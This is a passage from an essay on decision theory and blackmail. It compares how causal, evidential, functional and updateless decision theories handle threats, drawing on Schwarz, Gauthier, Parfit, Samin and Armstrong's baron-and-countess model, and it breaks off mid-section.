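Both agents face the same 0.4% chance of a scandal. The first agent's willingness to pay adds $99.6 million to its expected loss and gains it nothing. Before any message arrived, even an EDT agent would prefer a policy of refusing, because its policy would not yet be evidence about the scandal. It goes wrong only when it takes the message as given and then treats its answer as evidence about the scandal.

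Although the problem has "blackmail" in its name, the researcher makes no threat in the sense used so far, because he doesn't promise to do anything harmful if the agent refuses.

XOR Blackmail is a later version of the problem, named after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, following the same rule as the researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case against a well-known defence of EDT, according to which agents who know their own inclinations will stop treating their acts as evidence about things they cannot affect. Self-knowledge doesn't help the homeowner, because the predictor's rule guarantees that anyone who has received the letter has termites if she refuses and none if she pays.

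Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, calculated what an FDT homeowner would expect to lose. If *t* is the probability of termites, the losses are:

Pay: $1,001,000 × *t* + $1,000 × (1 − *t*)

Refuse: $1,000,000 × *t*

Someone with a policy of paying loses the $1,000 only if she has no termites, because the predictor sends no letter to a payer who has them. A policy of refusing therefore saves her $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on average, where *t* is the probability that she has termites. This is positive unless she is certain to have them.

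CDT and FDT agree about what the homeowner should do, but they disagree about what would have happened if she had done otherwise. Suppose she has termites, receives the letter and refuses to pay. According to CDT, if she had paid, the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000. The predictor's letter would then have been false. According to FDT, if she had paid, no letter would have come, and she would still have termites.

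The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but think he relied on the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, where FDT gives the same advice as EDT. XOR Blackmail is a better test because CDT and FDT both reject EDT's answer. Levinstein and Soares consider this case a decisive objection to EDT, though they expect some readers will still be tempted to pay.

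### Which feature decides each verdict

The verdicts differ depending on whether the target's answer affects who gets a letter from the blackmailer and whether the harm comes only with the letter.

| Blackmailer | Does the target's answer affect whether the letter comes? | Does the harm come only with the letter? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, Counterfactual | yes | yes | pay | pay | refuse |
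| Evidential, XOR | yes | no | refuse | pay | refuse |
| One who starts the same program against everyone | no | yes | pay | pay | pay |

In the first row, FDT refuses only because both answers are yes. In the second row, refusing also keeps most letters away, but FDT would recommend it even if it didn't deter any, because paying doesn't prevent the harm. CDT's verdicts depend only on whether paying would now prevent the harm. EDT pays in all three rows because, once the letter has arrived, paying is always a sign of a smaller loss. In Retro Blackmail, the CDT agent's decision not to rewrite itself also depends on the researcher having copied its code before it could make the change.

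A blackmailer can be very good at choosing people who will pay even if her choice doesn't depend on how any particular target would answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on its decision. Suppose, similarly, that 99% of blue-eyed people pay blackmailers and that a blackmailer writes to every blue-eyed person and nobody else. She is right about 99% of her targets, but a blue-eyed FDT agent would get the letter even if it were going to refuse, so it pays.

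It can matter whether the blackmailer predicts what a target will do or only knows which decision theory he follows. Suppose she spares everyone with a reputation for following FDT, without working out what any of them would do. An FDT target who receives a letter by mistake should then pay, because his answer played no part in whether she wrote to him. His answer also plays no part if she can predict it but doesn't act on the prediction. In *The Blackmail Equation*, for example, the baron settles on blackmail because the countess's best reply to that tactic is to pay.

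A blackmailer's record of success may not reveal whether she predicts her victims' answers, because practically all of them might pay either way. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a forum post answering a critic of FDT, discusses a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep secrets whose exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000. The critic had specified only a one-in-a-googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) that she blackmails someone who would not give in. The post points out that this could mean two things. She might predict each person's answer and be wrong once in a googol times, in which case FDT refuses. Or she might blackmail everyone in a population where only one person in a googol refuses, in which case FDT pays.

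## Refusing after the threat has arrived

Schwarz argues against FDT with a case in which someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz asks how that is even relevant when this victim has already received it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

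Schwarz adds two conditions. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT might be in this position. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot discourage later blackmailers.

A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer whose demand was small enough. Schwarz agrees, but replies that the agent would still refuse to pay $1 to some highly reliable blackmailers, which is enough for his objection to FDT.

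If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, refusing is the better policy only if a refuser gets less than one threat for every 100,000 that a payer gets. Hardly any real victim could be that sure his blackmailer avoids threatening refusers, so in practice an FDT agent would nearly always pay the $1. Schwarz's objection is about what a victim who was that sure should do according to FDT.

### Three replies

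*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a forum post defending FDT, replies that FDT agents never end up in this scenario, so it doesn't matter how they would fare in it. That would be true if the blackmailer were a perfect predictor, but Schwarz's first condition rules this out. A fallible blackmailer sends the letter to a few FDT agents, who are ruined even though they could have prevented it by paying $1.

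Another defender, whom a commenter quotes under Schwarz's post, suggests that the person who seems to be facing blackmail may exist only as a possibility the blackmailer is considering, and that this is very probably the case if he refuses. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The suggestion makes more sense if the blackmailer predicts people by running conscious simulations of them. But then a CDT agent who cared about the real victim would also have a reason to refuse, because his refusal inside the simulation might cause the blackmailer to leave that victim alone. Nothing in Schwarz's example implies a simulation, since a blackmailer might predict what someone will do by noticing that he looks nervous.

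The third reply is that FDT agents do better. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, since they get fewer threats. But of two people who have both received the letter, the one who pays does much better. Schwarz prefers to test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits that he cannot prove this is the right test, or show from neutral premises that the victim should pay.

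He also points out something odd about how FDT evaluates a refusal. If the theory's output is "refuse", the blackmailer probably sends no letter, so FDT recommends refusing mainly because of what happens when there is nothing to refuse. Deterrents often work like this, but people usually set them up in advance.

### Choosing an act and carrying out a plan

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz allows that an ideally rational agent might be able to bind herself in advance, turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. He thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but that a rational agent who had bound herself might still take one.

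The same distinction applies to the mayor. If a hypnotist has made her unable to give in to blackmail, she doesn't choose to refuse the crime boss, so Schwarz can approve of her visit to the hypnotist without approving of choosing to refuse. If she never saw a hypnotist, she still has a choice when the letter comes, and Schwarz thinks she should pay.

Schwarz uses a problem called Newcomb's Revenge to answer the suggestion that she should have bound herself long ago to act as successful agents do, in case she ever met a predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a demon has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if the demon found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the new problem. Those who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would take two leave with $1,001,000. Without knowing which problem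 is more likely to come up, we cannot say which disposition is better.

A commenter replies that people reward each other for being trustworthy all the time, while demons of this sort are rare. A similar reply applies to blackmail. A blackmailer who loses by threatening refusers has a reason to leave them alone, but someone who sought them out to punish them would need another motive. A gang leader who wants to make an example of defiant shopkeepers has such a motive, so the value of being disposed to refuse depends partly on how many people like him there are.

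Adopting a policy of refusing may not be enough, because an agent who can drop the policy will do better by dropping it once the threat has arrived. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines an agent who can lower the value of any outcome to herself but can never raise it. Before any threat, a mayor with this power could make paying worse for herself than refusing, for example by staking her career on never paying. After a threat, she could get herself to pay only by making refusing even worse than paying. She would then lose more than if she had just refused, so she refuses.

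In a related proposal, Schwarz gives a CDT agent a vengeful streak, so that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it, because the payoffs are part of the problem. That objection is fair for a thought experiment, but someone designing an agent can choose what it wants as well as how it decides. Neither proposal helps a victim who has ordinary desires and first thinks about blackmail when he opens the letter.

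### Gauthier and Parfit

Philosophers had much the same argument decades before FDT. David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. He applied this to nuclear deterrence in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), arguing that if a country's best protection is a sincere intention to retaliate, then it is rational for the country to retaliate if deterrence fails.

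David Lewis wrote in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) that it may be right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do it. He thought that retaliating would be irrational even if intending to retaliate was not. A target who refuses a threat is in a similar position to a country that retaliates after an attack. In both cases, the willingness to act was supposed to prevent the threat or attack, but the act itself comes too late to do so.

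In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) imagines two people who live on a desert island and cannot hide their intentions from each other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, and expects the bomber to see this and leave him alone. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

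Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to keep the coconut and die. He later added that this holds only if the threat-ignorer still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Someone whose disposition is about to kill him would usually fail this test, so he could rationally hand over the coconut. Parfit changes the story so that the disposition has already saved the man's life once. On Gauthier's revised view, he should now die for the coconut, because he has gained more from the disposition than he is about to lose. Parfit asks why he should remain a threat-ignorer "merely because this disposition once saved my life". It seems even clearer that he should give up the coconut when a rescue party has just landed on the beach and giving it up means he will soon be free.

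Parfit suggests that Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The threat-ignorer could then give up the coconut. But Gauthier also wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises, and this version would allow people to break any promise they could break secretly and profitably.

In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that this is rational, since it comes from a disposition that is good for him to have. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts was an unwelcome side effect.

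Refusing blackmail differs somewhat from burning the manuscripts, because the man could have been just as safe from the robber without burning anything, but the mayor cannot be a refuser unless she really would refuse. Parfit could still reply that the mayor is protected by the fact that she would refuse, and that an actual refusal comes too late to protect her from this threat.

Gauthier also argued that a person who thinks retaliation is irrational may be unable to intend it. The same might be true of refusing blackmail, in which case believing that refusing is rational could be useful. Parfit replied that being useful does not make a belief true. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality.

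By then Gauthier had changed his mind about deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) argues that someone whose threat has failed made it because he thought it was his best course of action, and now knows he was wrong. Gauthier proposes that an agent should stick to a commitment only if carrying it out leaves her better off than if she had never made it. A farmer who gets help with his harvest by sincerely promising to help his neighbour later should keep the promise, because the exchange still leaves him better off. Someone whose threat has failed should normally not carry it out.

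Gauthier's test gives the same answer as FDT in Parfit's Hitchhiker but not in Schwarz's blackmail case. The traveller is better off for being someone who pays, even after he has handed over the $1,000, because otherwise he would still be in the desert, so by this test he should pay the driver. Schwarz's victim is worse off for being someone who refuses, because otherwise he would have lost only $1. By the same test he should pay the blackmailer, whereas an FDT agent would refuse.

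Gauthier recognises that the test can prevent worthwhile exchanges. He imagines a farmer who would gain on average from exchanging help with his neighbour, but who has a 20% chance of ending up worse off than if he had worked alone. If the farmer would break his promise in that case, his neighbour will not help him. Gauthier therefore applies the test to a general policy instead of to each commitment separately. A firm that always retaliates against competitors who cut their prices may lose by retaliating on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy.

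The mayor could defend refusal in this way if her policy had prevented enough earlier threats. She loses 100 by refusing now. Without the policy, she would have paid 10 for this threat and 10 for each of the others, so the policy leaves her better off if it has prevented at least ten. But Parfit's objection about the threat-ignorer applies again. She keeps those savings whether or not she pays today, so it is unclear why they give her a reason to lose another 90 by refusing.

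Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee the best expected result as judged at every moment in a person's life. A policy that was best before the threat may require an act that is bad once the threat has arrived.

### What a threat tells a refuser

Parfit's bomber made his last threat in a lapse, without considering what sort of person he was threatening. If threateners usually leave refusers alone, a refuser who receives a threat learns something about the sender.

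Take a population in which 5% of blackmailers are unresponsive and threaten everybody. The other 95% threaten every mayor who would comply, and mistakenly threaten 1% of those who would refuse. Now suppose that 10,000 refusing mayors each meet one blackmailer:

- 500 of them meet an unresponsive blackmailer, and all 500 receive a threat;
- 9,500 of them meet a responsive blackmailer, and 95 receive a threat by mistake.

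Of the 595 threats, 500 come from unresponsive blackmailers. So a refuser who receives a threat should be about 84% sure that the blackmailer is unresponsive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(unresponsive | threat) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

A mayor who would comply learns nothing from a threat, because both kinds of blackmailer threaten her. She should remain 5% sure.

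Refusing was still the better policy beforehand. The 595 refusers who receive threats lose 100 each, an average of 5.95 across all 10,000 mayors, while compliers lose 10 each.

Once a threat has arrived, a CDT or EDT mayor updates on it, meaning she treats its arrival as settled, and pays. Her decision doesn't depend on the 84% figure, because refusing would lose her 90 more even if she knew that the blackmailer was responsive and had misjudged her. An updateless mayor agrees that the blackmailer is probably unresponsive, but she refuses because she follows the rule that looked best before the threat arrived, when this probability was 5%.

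Responsive blackmailers predict what a mayor would do on receiving a threat, so if she were a refuser only until a threat arrived and then paid, most of them would predict that she would pay. If she could do this without their noticing, she would do better still, with an average loss of only about 0.6.

The updateless mayor can use evidence about the blackmailer other than the threat's arrival. For example, she could decide in advance to pay if the letter is obviously a circular sent to every mayor in the country, provided that responsive blackmailers never send circulars. But she can't use the threat's arrival itself as evidence that the blackmailer is unresponsive and pay for that reason, because a threat arrives every time she applies her rule, so she would always pay.

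She would also run into trouble if she used the letter to work out which kind of blackmailer she is probably facing, but still treated her answer as affecting whether a responsive one writes. If she expects to refuse, she puts the chance that he is unresponsive at 84%. Refusing then has an expected loss of about 84, so she should pay. If she expects to pay, she learns nothing from the letter and the chance is still 5%. Refusing then has an expected loss of 5.95, so she should refuse. Whichever answer she expects to give, this calculation leads her to the opposite one. An FDT agent avoids this by using the original 5% throughout.

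### Does a threat prove that refusing could never have worked?

One might go further and claim that if a true refuser receives a threat, the threatener's decision cannot have depended on her answer. FDT would then seem to have no reason to refuse, and the best policy and the best act would no longer conflict.

If the responsive blackmailers are perfect predictors, they never threaten a refuser, so any threat a refuser receives comes from an unresponsive blackmailer. The claim is then correct, as long as she is certain that she would refuse. If she was also certain that this blackmailer was responsive and a perfect predictor, she was wrong about him or about herself, because such a blackmailer would not have sent a refuser the letter.

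Few people can be certain how they would react to a threat of ruin. Suppose the mayor is 90% sure that she would refuse, and that the responsive blackmailers are perfect. She is certain to get a threat if she would pay, and has a 5% chance of getting one if she would refuse, so the overall chance of a threat is 14.5%. If one arrives, the probability that she would pay rises from 10% to 69%, while the probability that the blackmailer is unresponsive is 34%. The threat is therefore stronger evidence that she would pay than that the blackmailer would have threatened her either way.

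If the responsive blackmailers make mistakes, the claim is false even for a mayor who is certain she would refuse. The table shows the results for different error rates when 5% of blackmailers are unresponsive. A complier loses 10 in every row.

| Chance that a responsive blackmailer threatens a refuser | Refuser's expected loss before any threat | Chance that a blackmailer who threatens a refuser is unresponsive |
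|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5.1 | 98% |
| 1% | 5.95 | 84% |
| 5% | 9.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 14.5 | 34% |

As responsive blackmailers get better at predicting who will refuse, refusal becomes a better policy, but any threat a refuser does receive is also more likely to come from someone refusal cannot deter.

At an error rate of 1%, 95 of the 595 threats come from responsive blackmailers. Their decisions did depend on what the mayors would do, since they would have threatened all 9,500 mayors they met if those mayors had been compliers. But because these blackmailers threaten every complier, each of the 595 mayors would have received a threat even if she had been a complier. She can therefore be sure that being a refuser did not help her this time, just as a vaccinated person who catches the disease knows that the vaccine did not prevent that infection. The other 9,405 mayors, who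 never received a threat, are the ones who gained from being refusers.

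## Threateners who make themselves unresponsive

If the mayor refuses responsive blackmailers and pays unresponsive ones, a responsive blackmailer who knows her rule can profit by becoming unresponsive. The rule may appeal to her because refusal deters only responsive blackmailers. If 5% of blackmailers are unresponsive, she can always tell who they are, and none become unresponsive because of her rule, she loses an average of 0.5 under it, compared with 5 if she refuses everyone.

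### The reward for converting

Suppose the crime boss knows that the mayor follows this rule. If he stays responsive, she would refuse him, so he leaves her alone and gets 0. But he can instead give her secret to a program that checks nothing about her, threatens her, and publishes the secret if she refuses. Once he can no longer stop the program, he is as unresponsive as someone who never cared what she would do, so she pays and he gains 20.

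Out of every 100 blackmailers, 5 were unresponsive to begin with. If 45 of the other 95 (about 47%) convert in this way, half of all blackmailers are unresponsive and the mayor loses 5 on average under her rule. She would lose the same amount by refusing everyone, since nobody gains by converting against a mayor who never pays. If more than 45 convert, she loses more under her rule than she would by refusing everyone. If all 95 convert, she loses 10 on average, the same as if she paid every blackmailer.

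*The Blackmail Equation*, in which Stuart Armstrong presents his understanding of a model by Yudkowsky, describes a baron who can blackmail a countess over their affair. He can bind himself to keep quiet whatever she does, to tell everyone whatever she does, to tell only if she pays, or to tell only if she doesn't. Each would lose 100 if the affair were exposed, and the payment is 10. The baron reasons that the countess will treat his choice as fixed and pick her best reply. She pays only if he has bound himself to tell if she doesn't, so that option earns him 10, while the others earn him 0 or −100.

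Armstrong points out that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace, because he expects never to have to do it. But with 10 to gain and 100 to lose, he should bind himself to the threat only if he is more than 91% sure that his victim will pay.

### Asking why the threatener is unresponsive

A user called FAWS proposed a repair in the first comment under Armstrong's 2010 post. FAWS suggested that the countess pay blackmailers who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, unless they made themselves that way because she pays such blackmailers. FAWS then gave a shorter version, in which she pays only "irrationally blackmailing agents who were never deliberately modified into such by anyone".

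Another commenter objected that this would leave her open to any normal blackmailer. The reply was that most normal blackmailers don't bother people they know they can't blackmail, so they are not irrational enough to qualify. This claim about how real blackmailers behave could be wrong.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that the solution was probably to "respond to offers, not to threats". One reply was that nobody yet had a decision procedure that reliably did this. Another was that the rule is easy to follow when rational agents know everything about each other, but becomes very complicated once they are uncertain. Another commenter asked what one should do when blackmailed by a jumble of wires, which has no reasons for anything it does.

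FAWS's proposal gives the mayor a third rule. The table shows her average loss under all three rules, depending on how many of the 95 responsive blackmailers convert. It assumes that she can see who has converted.

| Mayor's rule | Blackmailer's gain from converting | None convert | Half convert | All convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone who is unresponsive | 20 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | −1 | 5 | 52.5 | 100 |
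| Pay only those who were always unresponsive | −1 | 0.5 | 48 | 95.5 |

If blackmailers know that she follows the third rule, they have no reason to convert and she loses only 0.5, even though the rule looks terrible on the right-hand side of the table. Under the first rule, they all have a reason to convert and she loses 10. The third rule is therefore better as long as fewer than 10% of the responsive blackmailers convert anyway, perhaps because they have misjudged her. A blackmailer might also resolve to convert regardless of her rule, which would lead to a contest between two committed parties.

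The same idea came up in the discussion of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). Samin mainly proposes giving in to an unfair demand with a probability chosen so that the threatener gains slightly less on average than from a fair split. He adds that one should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even though its behaviour doesn't seem to depend on one's response. A commenter raised the case of a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car. The driver should surely swerve, the commenter argued, and if so, people have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders.

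Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with very predictable behaviour in a game with known payoffs. He thinks an agent that follows FDT or a similar theory would swerve to avoid a natural boulder, unless swerving caused more boulders to come its way. He thinks it would not swerve if someone had turned into a boulder, or made one, because they expected agents to swerve.

### Hazards, trades and enforcement

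This test can also help distinguish threats from other situations where someone faces a bad choice. One way to apply it is to ask what the other party would have done if nobody ever gave way.

A natural boulder would still roll down the hill, and a lender would still repossess the house because he can sell it. Samin similarly says that a tenant should pay the rent if the landlord would otherwise evict him to let the flat to someone else, provided the landlord hasn't changed himself to make it look this way. By the same reasoning, a landlord is making a threat if he would evict a tenant at a loss and leave the flat empty just to keep his other tenants paying.

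Some brutal demands also pass the test. Robbers who could kill a farmer and take all his wheat may offer to leave with half. If they would be willing to kill him even if farmers never gave in, he should hand over the half. So the advice to refuse threats gives no protection against people strong enough to take what they want.

Suppose someone is torturing prisoners and offers to stop for a price. If he tortures them because he enjoys it, he would continue without a deal, so a deal leaves both sides better off. If he started only because he hoped to be paid to stop, a buyer known never to pay would have prevented the torture. He may also have cultivated a taste for cruelty long ago so that his offers would look like honest trades. The test would still count this as a threat, so the buyer might have to investigate the torturer's distant past. If he started because he wrongly expected a buyer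 who never pays to pay him, the buyer still refuses and the prisoners suffer as a result.

It is harder to draw the line between blackmail and trade. One might say that a blackmailer takes an action that is bad for him in itself and worthwhile only if it forces his target to do what he wants, and that the target would rather he couldn't take it. Armstrong's baron does this when he gives an acolyte love letters that would embarrass both the baron and the countess, with orders to publish them unless she hands over a priceless vase. A servant then breaks the vase, so the countess can't comply. The acolyte publishes the letters, and the baron suffers from a threat he had expected never to carry out.

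This definition fits the letters, but it also fits a case that looks more like sharp trading. The countess owns the left sandal of a winged pair. The baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop and rushes off to buy it. He has no use for a single sandal and buys it only because he expects her to pay him more than the shop charges. She would rather he couldn't do this, because then she would buy it from the shop herself.

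Asking what the baron would have done if nobody ever gave way doesn't settle this case, because no merchant would stock anything if nobody ever bought from him. Unlike a merchant who brings a sandal from a distant city, the baron leaves the countess worse off than she would have been without him. If people know that she never buys from anyone who gets in ahead of her, they have less reason to try, which is also the advantage of refusing blackmail.

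Even if the countess knows exactly why the baron made a commitment, she may not know what price would be fair. Suppose the baron works out that a sandal has cost him 19.98 silver pieces, and he orders his acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he doesn't get at least 20 for it. He would have made a profit at 19.99, so the order serves only to make the countess pay more. Many final offers in ordinary bargaining serve the same purpose.

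Legal punishment is also a difficult case. One commenter under Samin's post argues that locking criminals up to prevent further crimes makes sense, but that threatening punishment purely to deter would not work on smarter people. Another replies that the state has an interest in punishing offenders anyway, because this discourages others. But punishment discourages others only if they respond to threats. If nobody did, the state would have no reason to punish people as an example, so by this test purely deterrent punishment is a threat.

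The test doesn't always help victims, either. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, promises to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. The archduke presumably doesn't want to shoot someone who would blackmail her despite the promise, so his promise is a threat too. If the baron should refuse to give in to all such threats, the archduke can't protect his sister by making one.

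### When the origin is hidden

The mayor can rarely see how a blackmailer came to be unresponsive. The commenters under *The Blackmail Equation* argued about this by comparing the baron to a computer program that can rewrite itself. One held that only his original code matters, because it contains the strategy that led him to rewrite himself, and that the new code is useful only as evidence about the original. Another pointed out that the baron could destroy every copy of the original, but thought he would not rewrite himself because a wise countess would refuse to pay a baron who had, though this deters him only if she can tell that he has done so.

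Suppose the mayor pays any threatener who seems always to have been unresponsive, and converts pretend that they always were. The crime boss gains 20 if he fools her and loses 1 if he doesn't, so trying is worthwhile if his chance of fooling her is above 1 in 21. To deter him, she has to expose more than 95% of converts.

If she can do this, nobody converts, and she can tolerate mistakes about the blackmailers who were always unresponsive. She loses 100 instead of 10 each time she wrongly refuses one of them. But even if she made this mistake every time, she would lose only 5 on average, the same as if she refused everyone.

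If she identifies only 90% of converts, a convert gains 1.1 on average, so all 95 responsive blackmailers convert. She pays about a tenth of them and refuses the rest, losing about 87 on average. That is far more than the 10 she would lose by paying everyone or the 5 she would lose by refusing everyone. Unless she is very good at telling how blackmailers became unresponsive, she would do better not to try.

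Other threateners are easier to deter because they have more to lose. Alice would give up if Bob could expose more than two-thirds of converts, and the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail would give up if her target could expose just one in a thousand.

One commenter under Samin's post says that uncertainty about whom one is facing is part of the game. On this view, the possibility of deception is not a problem for FDT in particular, though the commenter expects that smarter agents could often fool us. This seems right, but it doesn't help the mayor decide whom to pay.

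A target may have other options besides giving in and suffering the threatened harm. Asked about an animal charging at the car, Samin imagines that some agents can turn into animals and that the driver can't tell them from real ones. He suggests that the driver could sometimes use a tranquilizer gun. The mayor's equivalent might be to publish the secret herself in the least damaging way she can. If she would lose 40 that way instead of 100, refusing would harm her much less, whatever kind of blackmailer she faced.

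### Dispositions that nobody chose

A blackmailer may also be unresponsive because he has a violent temper that neither he nor anyone else chose. Under FAWS's short version, the mayor should pay him. But if mayors pay such men, blackmail becomes profitable for them and more of them will take it up. Suppose no responsive blackmailer becomes unresponsive and their number stays at 95, while the number of violent-tempered ones starts at 5 and doubles every year. After five years there are 160 violent-tempered blackmailers, and the mayor loses more by paying them than she would have lost by refusing all blackmailers, if refusal had kept the violent-tempered ones at 5.

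One reply is that the mayor should ask whether these men are blackmailing people because targets give way, even if nobody planned it. She would then refuse hot-tempered men who took up blackmail because it paid. She would also refuse a gang that had hired only hot-tempered men, even though the men had never changed.

But this broader test covers too much. Some animals may charge at intruders because their ancestors' rivals backed off when charged. A hiker who stands her ground for this reason may well be trampled, and she won't change how the species evolved. She needs to know whether her own policy affects whether the animal charges, not why animals charge.

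### Delegates and routine threats

A threatener can also send someone who has no power to respond. One commenter on Samin's post gives the example of customer service staff whose main goal is to send unhappy customers away with nothing, without ever referring the call to a superior. Arguing with them is useless if they have no authority to offer anything better.

Another commenter replies that the agent who matters is the one who sent the messenger. Someone who turns himself into a rock for one encounter and collects the gains afterwards is still an agent, and so is someone who sends a rock. The customer should therefore ask what the company would respond to. But the company may have arranged never to hear about individual customers, so it would notice if thousands of them refused to give up but not if one did.

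Prosecutors who threaten every defendant with a heavy sentence create a similar problem. Armstrong argues in *Blackmail, continued* that they need to punish someone harshly now and then to keep the threat credible. If a defendant announces that she will reject every deal, they may simply choose to punish her.

Suppose the crime boss's program writes to 100 mayors, and he gains 20 from each one who pays and loses 1 for each one who refuses. If 30 refuse, he gains 1,370. If one more mayor refuses, he still gains 1,349, and she ends up 90 worse off than if she had paid. He would lose money only if at least 96 refused.

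Under the longer version of FAWS, a mayor who receives one of these messages should pay, because the boss would have set up the program even if she had never made exceptions for people like him. Under the short version, she should refuse, because he deliberately made himself unresponsive. Samin's view matches the short version. He says someone who becomes a boulder because he expects some agents to swerve is making a threat, even if he never tried to predict this kind of agent in particular. But if the mayor compares policies by their expected results, she should pay, since refusing leaves her 90 worse off and prevents nothing.

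Yudkowsky makes a more general case for refusal in a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it could always behave like one. An agent gains from being able to respond to good offers, but "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats". He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish agents for deciding in particular ways.

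The game in the title is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Here, either player can also choose "Nuke", which lowers both players' scores by 100. A program that nukes everyone who doesn't cooperate will also nuke a rock, which never cooperates. A player who gives in to this program does better than the rock. Behaving like a rock protects a player only from opponents who check what they are facing before deciding whether to threaten it.

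A mayor has a better reason to refuse a routine threat if many other mayors reason as she does. Armstrong accepts that if everyone were updateless, everyone should refuse the prosecutors' deals, and the prosecutors would never make the threats. Not all of the 100 mayors in the example would have to be updateless. If 96 of them use the same decision procedure, and the boss knows this, their procedure determines whether he profits. By refusing, they would give him a reason not to start the program.

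## When the blackmailer is updateless too

Mayors who refuse as a group are counting on the crime boss to drop a plan that would lose him money. A boss who follows CDT would drop it. An updateless boss might go ahead anyway, because he too can choose the policy that would have looked best before he knew what sort of mayors he would meet.

The crime boss can use hypnosis too. Suppose hypnosis against blackmail has become so common that he expects the next mayor to undergo it on her first day in office. On election night, he sends the winner a video of his own session, in which the hypnotist implants the suggestion to blackmail her even if she can no longer give in. If she goes through with her hypnosis, she will refuse his threat and lose 100, but if she cancels it, she can pay him and lose only 10.

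The boss wins because he bound himself first and she knows it. But an updateless agent doesn't need a hypnotist, since it already follows the policy it would have wanted to bind itself to. If both sides are updateless, it is unclear what it would mean for either of them to be first.

### A policy of threatening everyone

A CDT boss who has studied the mayor takes her policy as given and leaves her alone if she would refuse, as the standard argument assumes.

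An updateless boss follows the policy that looked best before he had studied anyone. Suppose he believed then that 20% of mayors are adaptable and the other 80% refuse everybody. An adaptable mayor foresees the boss's policy and picks the best reply to it, so she refuses a boss who leaves refusers alone and pays one who threatens everyone. If he threatens only those who would pay, no mayor pays him and he gets 0. If he threatens everyone, he gains 20 from each adaptable mayor and loses 1 on each of the others, for an average gain of 3.2 per mayor. Threatening everyone is better as long as more than 1 in 21 mayors are adaptable.

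Now the blackmailer meets a mayor who he knows will refuse. He threatens her anyway, publishes her secret and loses 1. An FDT target is in much the same position when he refuses a blackmailer who wrongly expected him to give in. Both knowingly do something that leaves them worse off, because it belongs to a policy that looked best earlier.

The blackmailer would save money by sparing mayors who refuse everybody. But if he spares all refusers, adaptable mayors have a reason to refuse as well, and he is back to 0. He could safely spare only those who would have refused even if it did them no good, so he would need to know why each mayor refuses. He would then be applying FAWS's test by origin to his targets.

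A CDT boss can also end up threatening everyone. If he can show the mayor a binding commitment before she settles on a policy, he has a causal reason to make one. He differs from an updateless boss when the mayor has already predicted what the boss will do and chosen her policy accordingly. A CDT boss can no longer affect her prediction, so he leaves her alone if she has decided to refuse, and she can foresee this. An updateless boss who also shares FDT's view of predictions still treats her prediction as depending on his policy.

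### The baron and the countess

Armstrong's story of the baron and the countess is an early attempt to say when one side can get the other to accept its policy as given. These are the payoffs in *The Blackmail Equation*:

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | baron −90, countess −110 | baron −100, countess −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | baron +10, countess −10 | baron 0, countess 0 |

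Silence is always better for the baron by 100, so he has to bind himself to a tactic in advance. He judges each of his four tactics by the countess's best reply to it:

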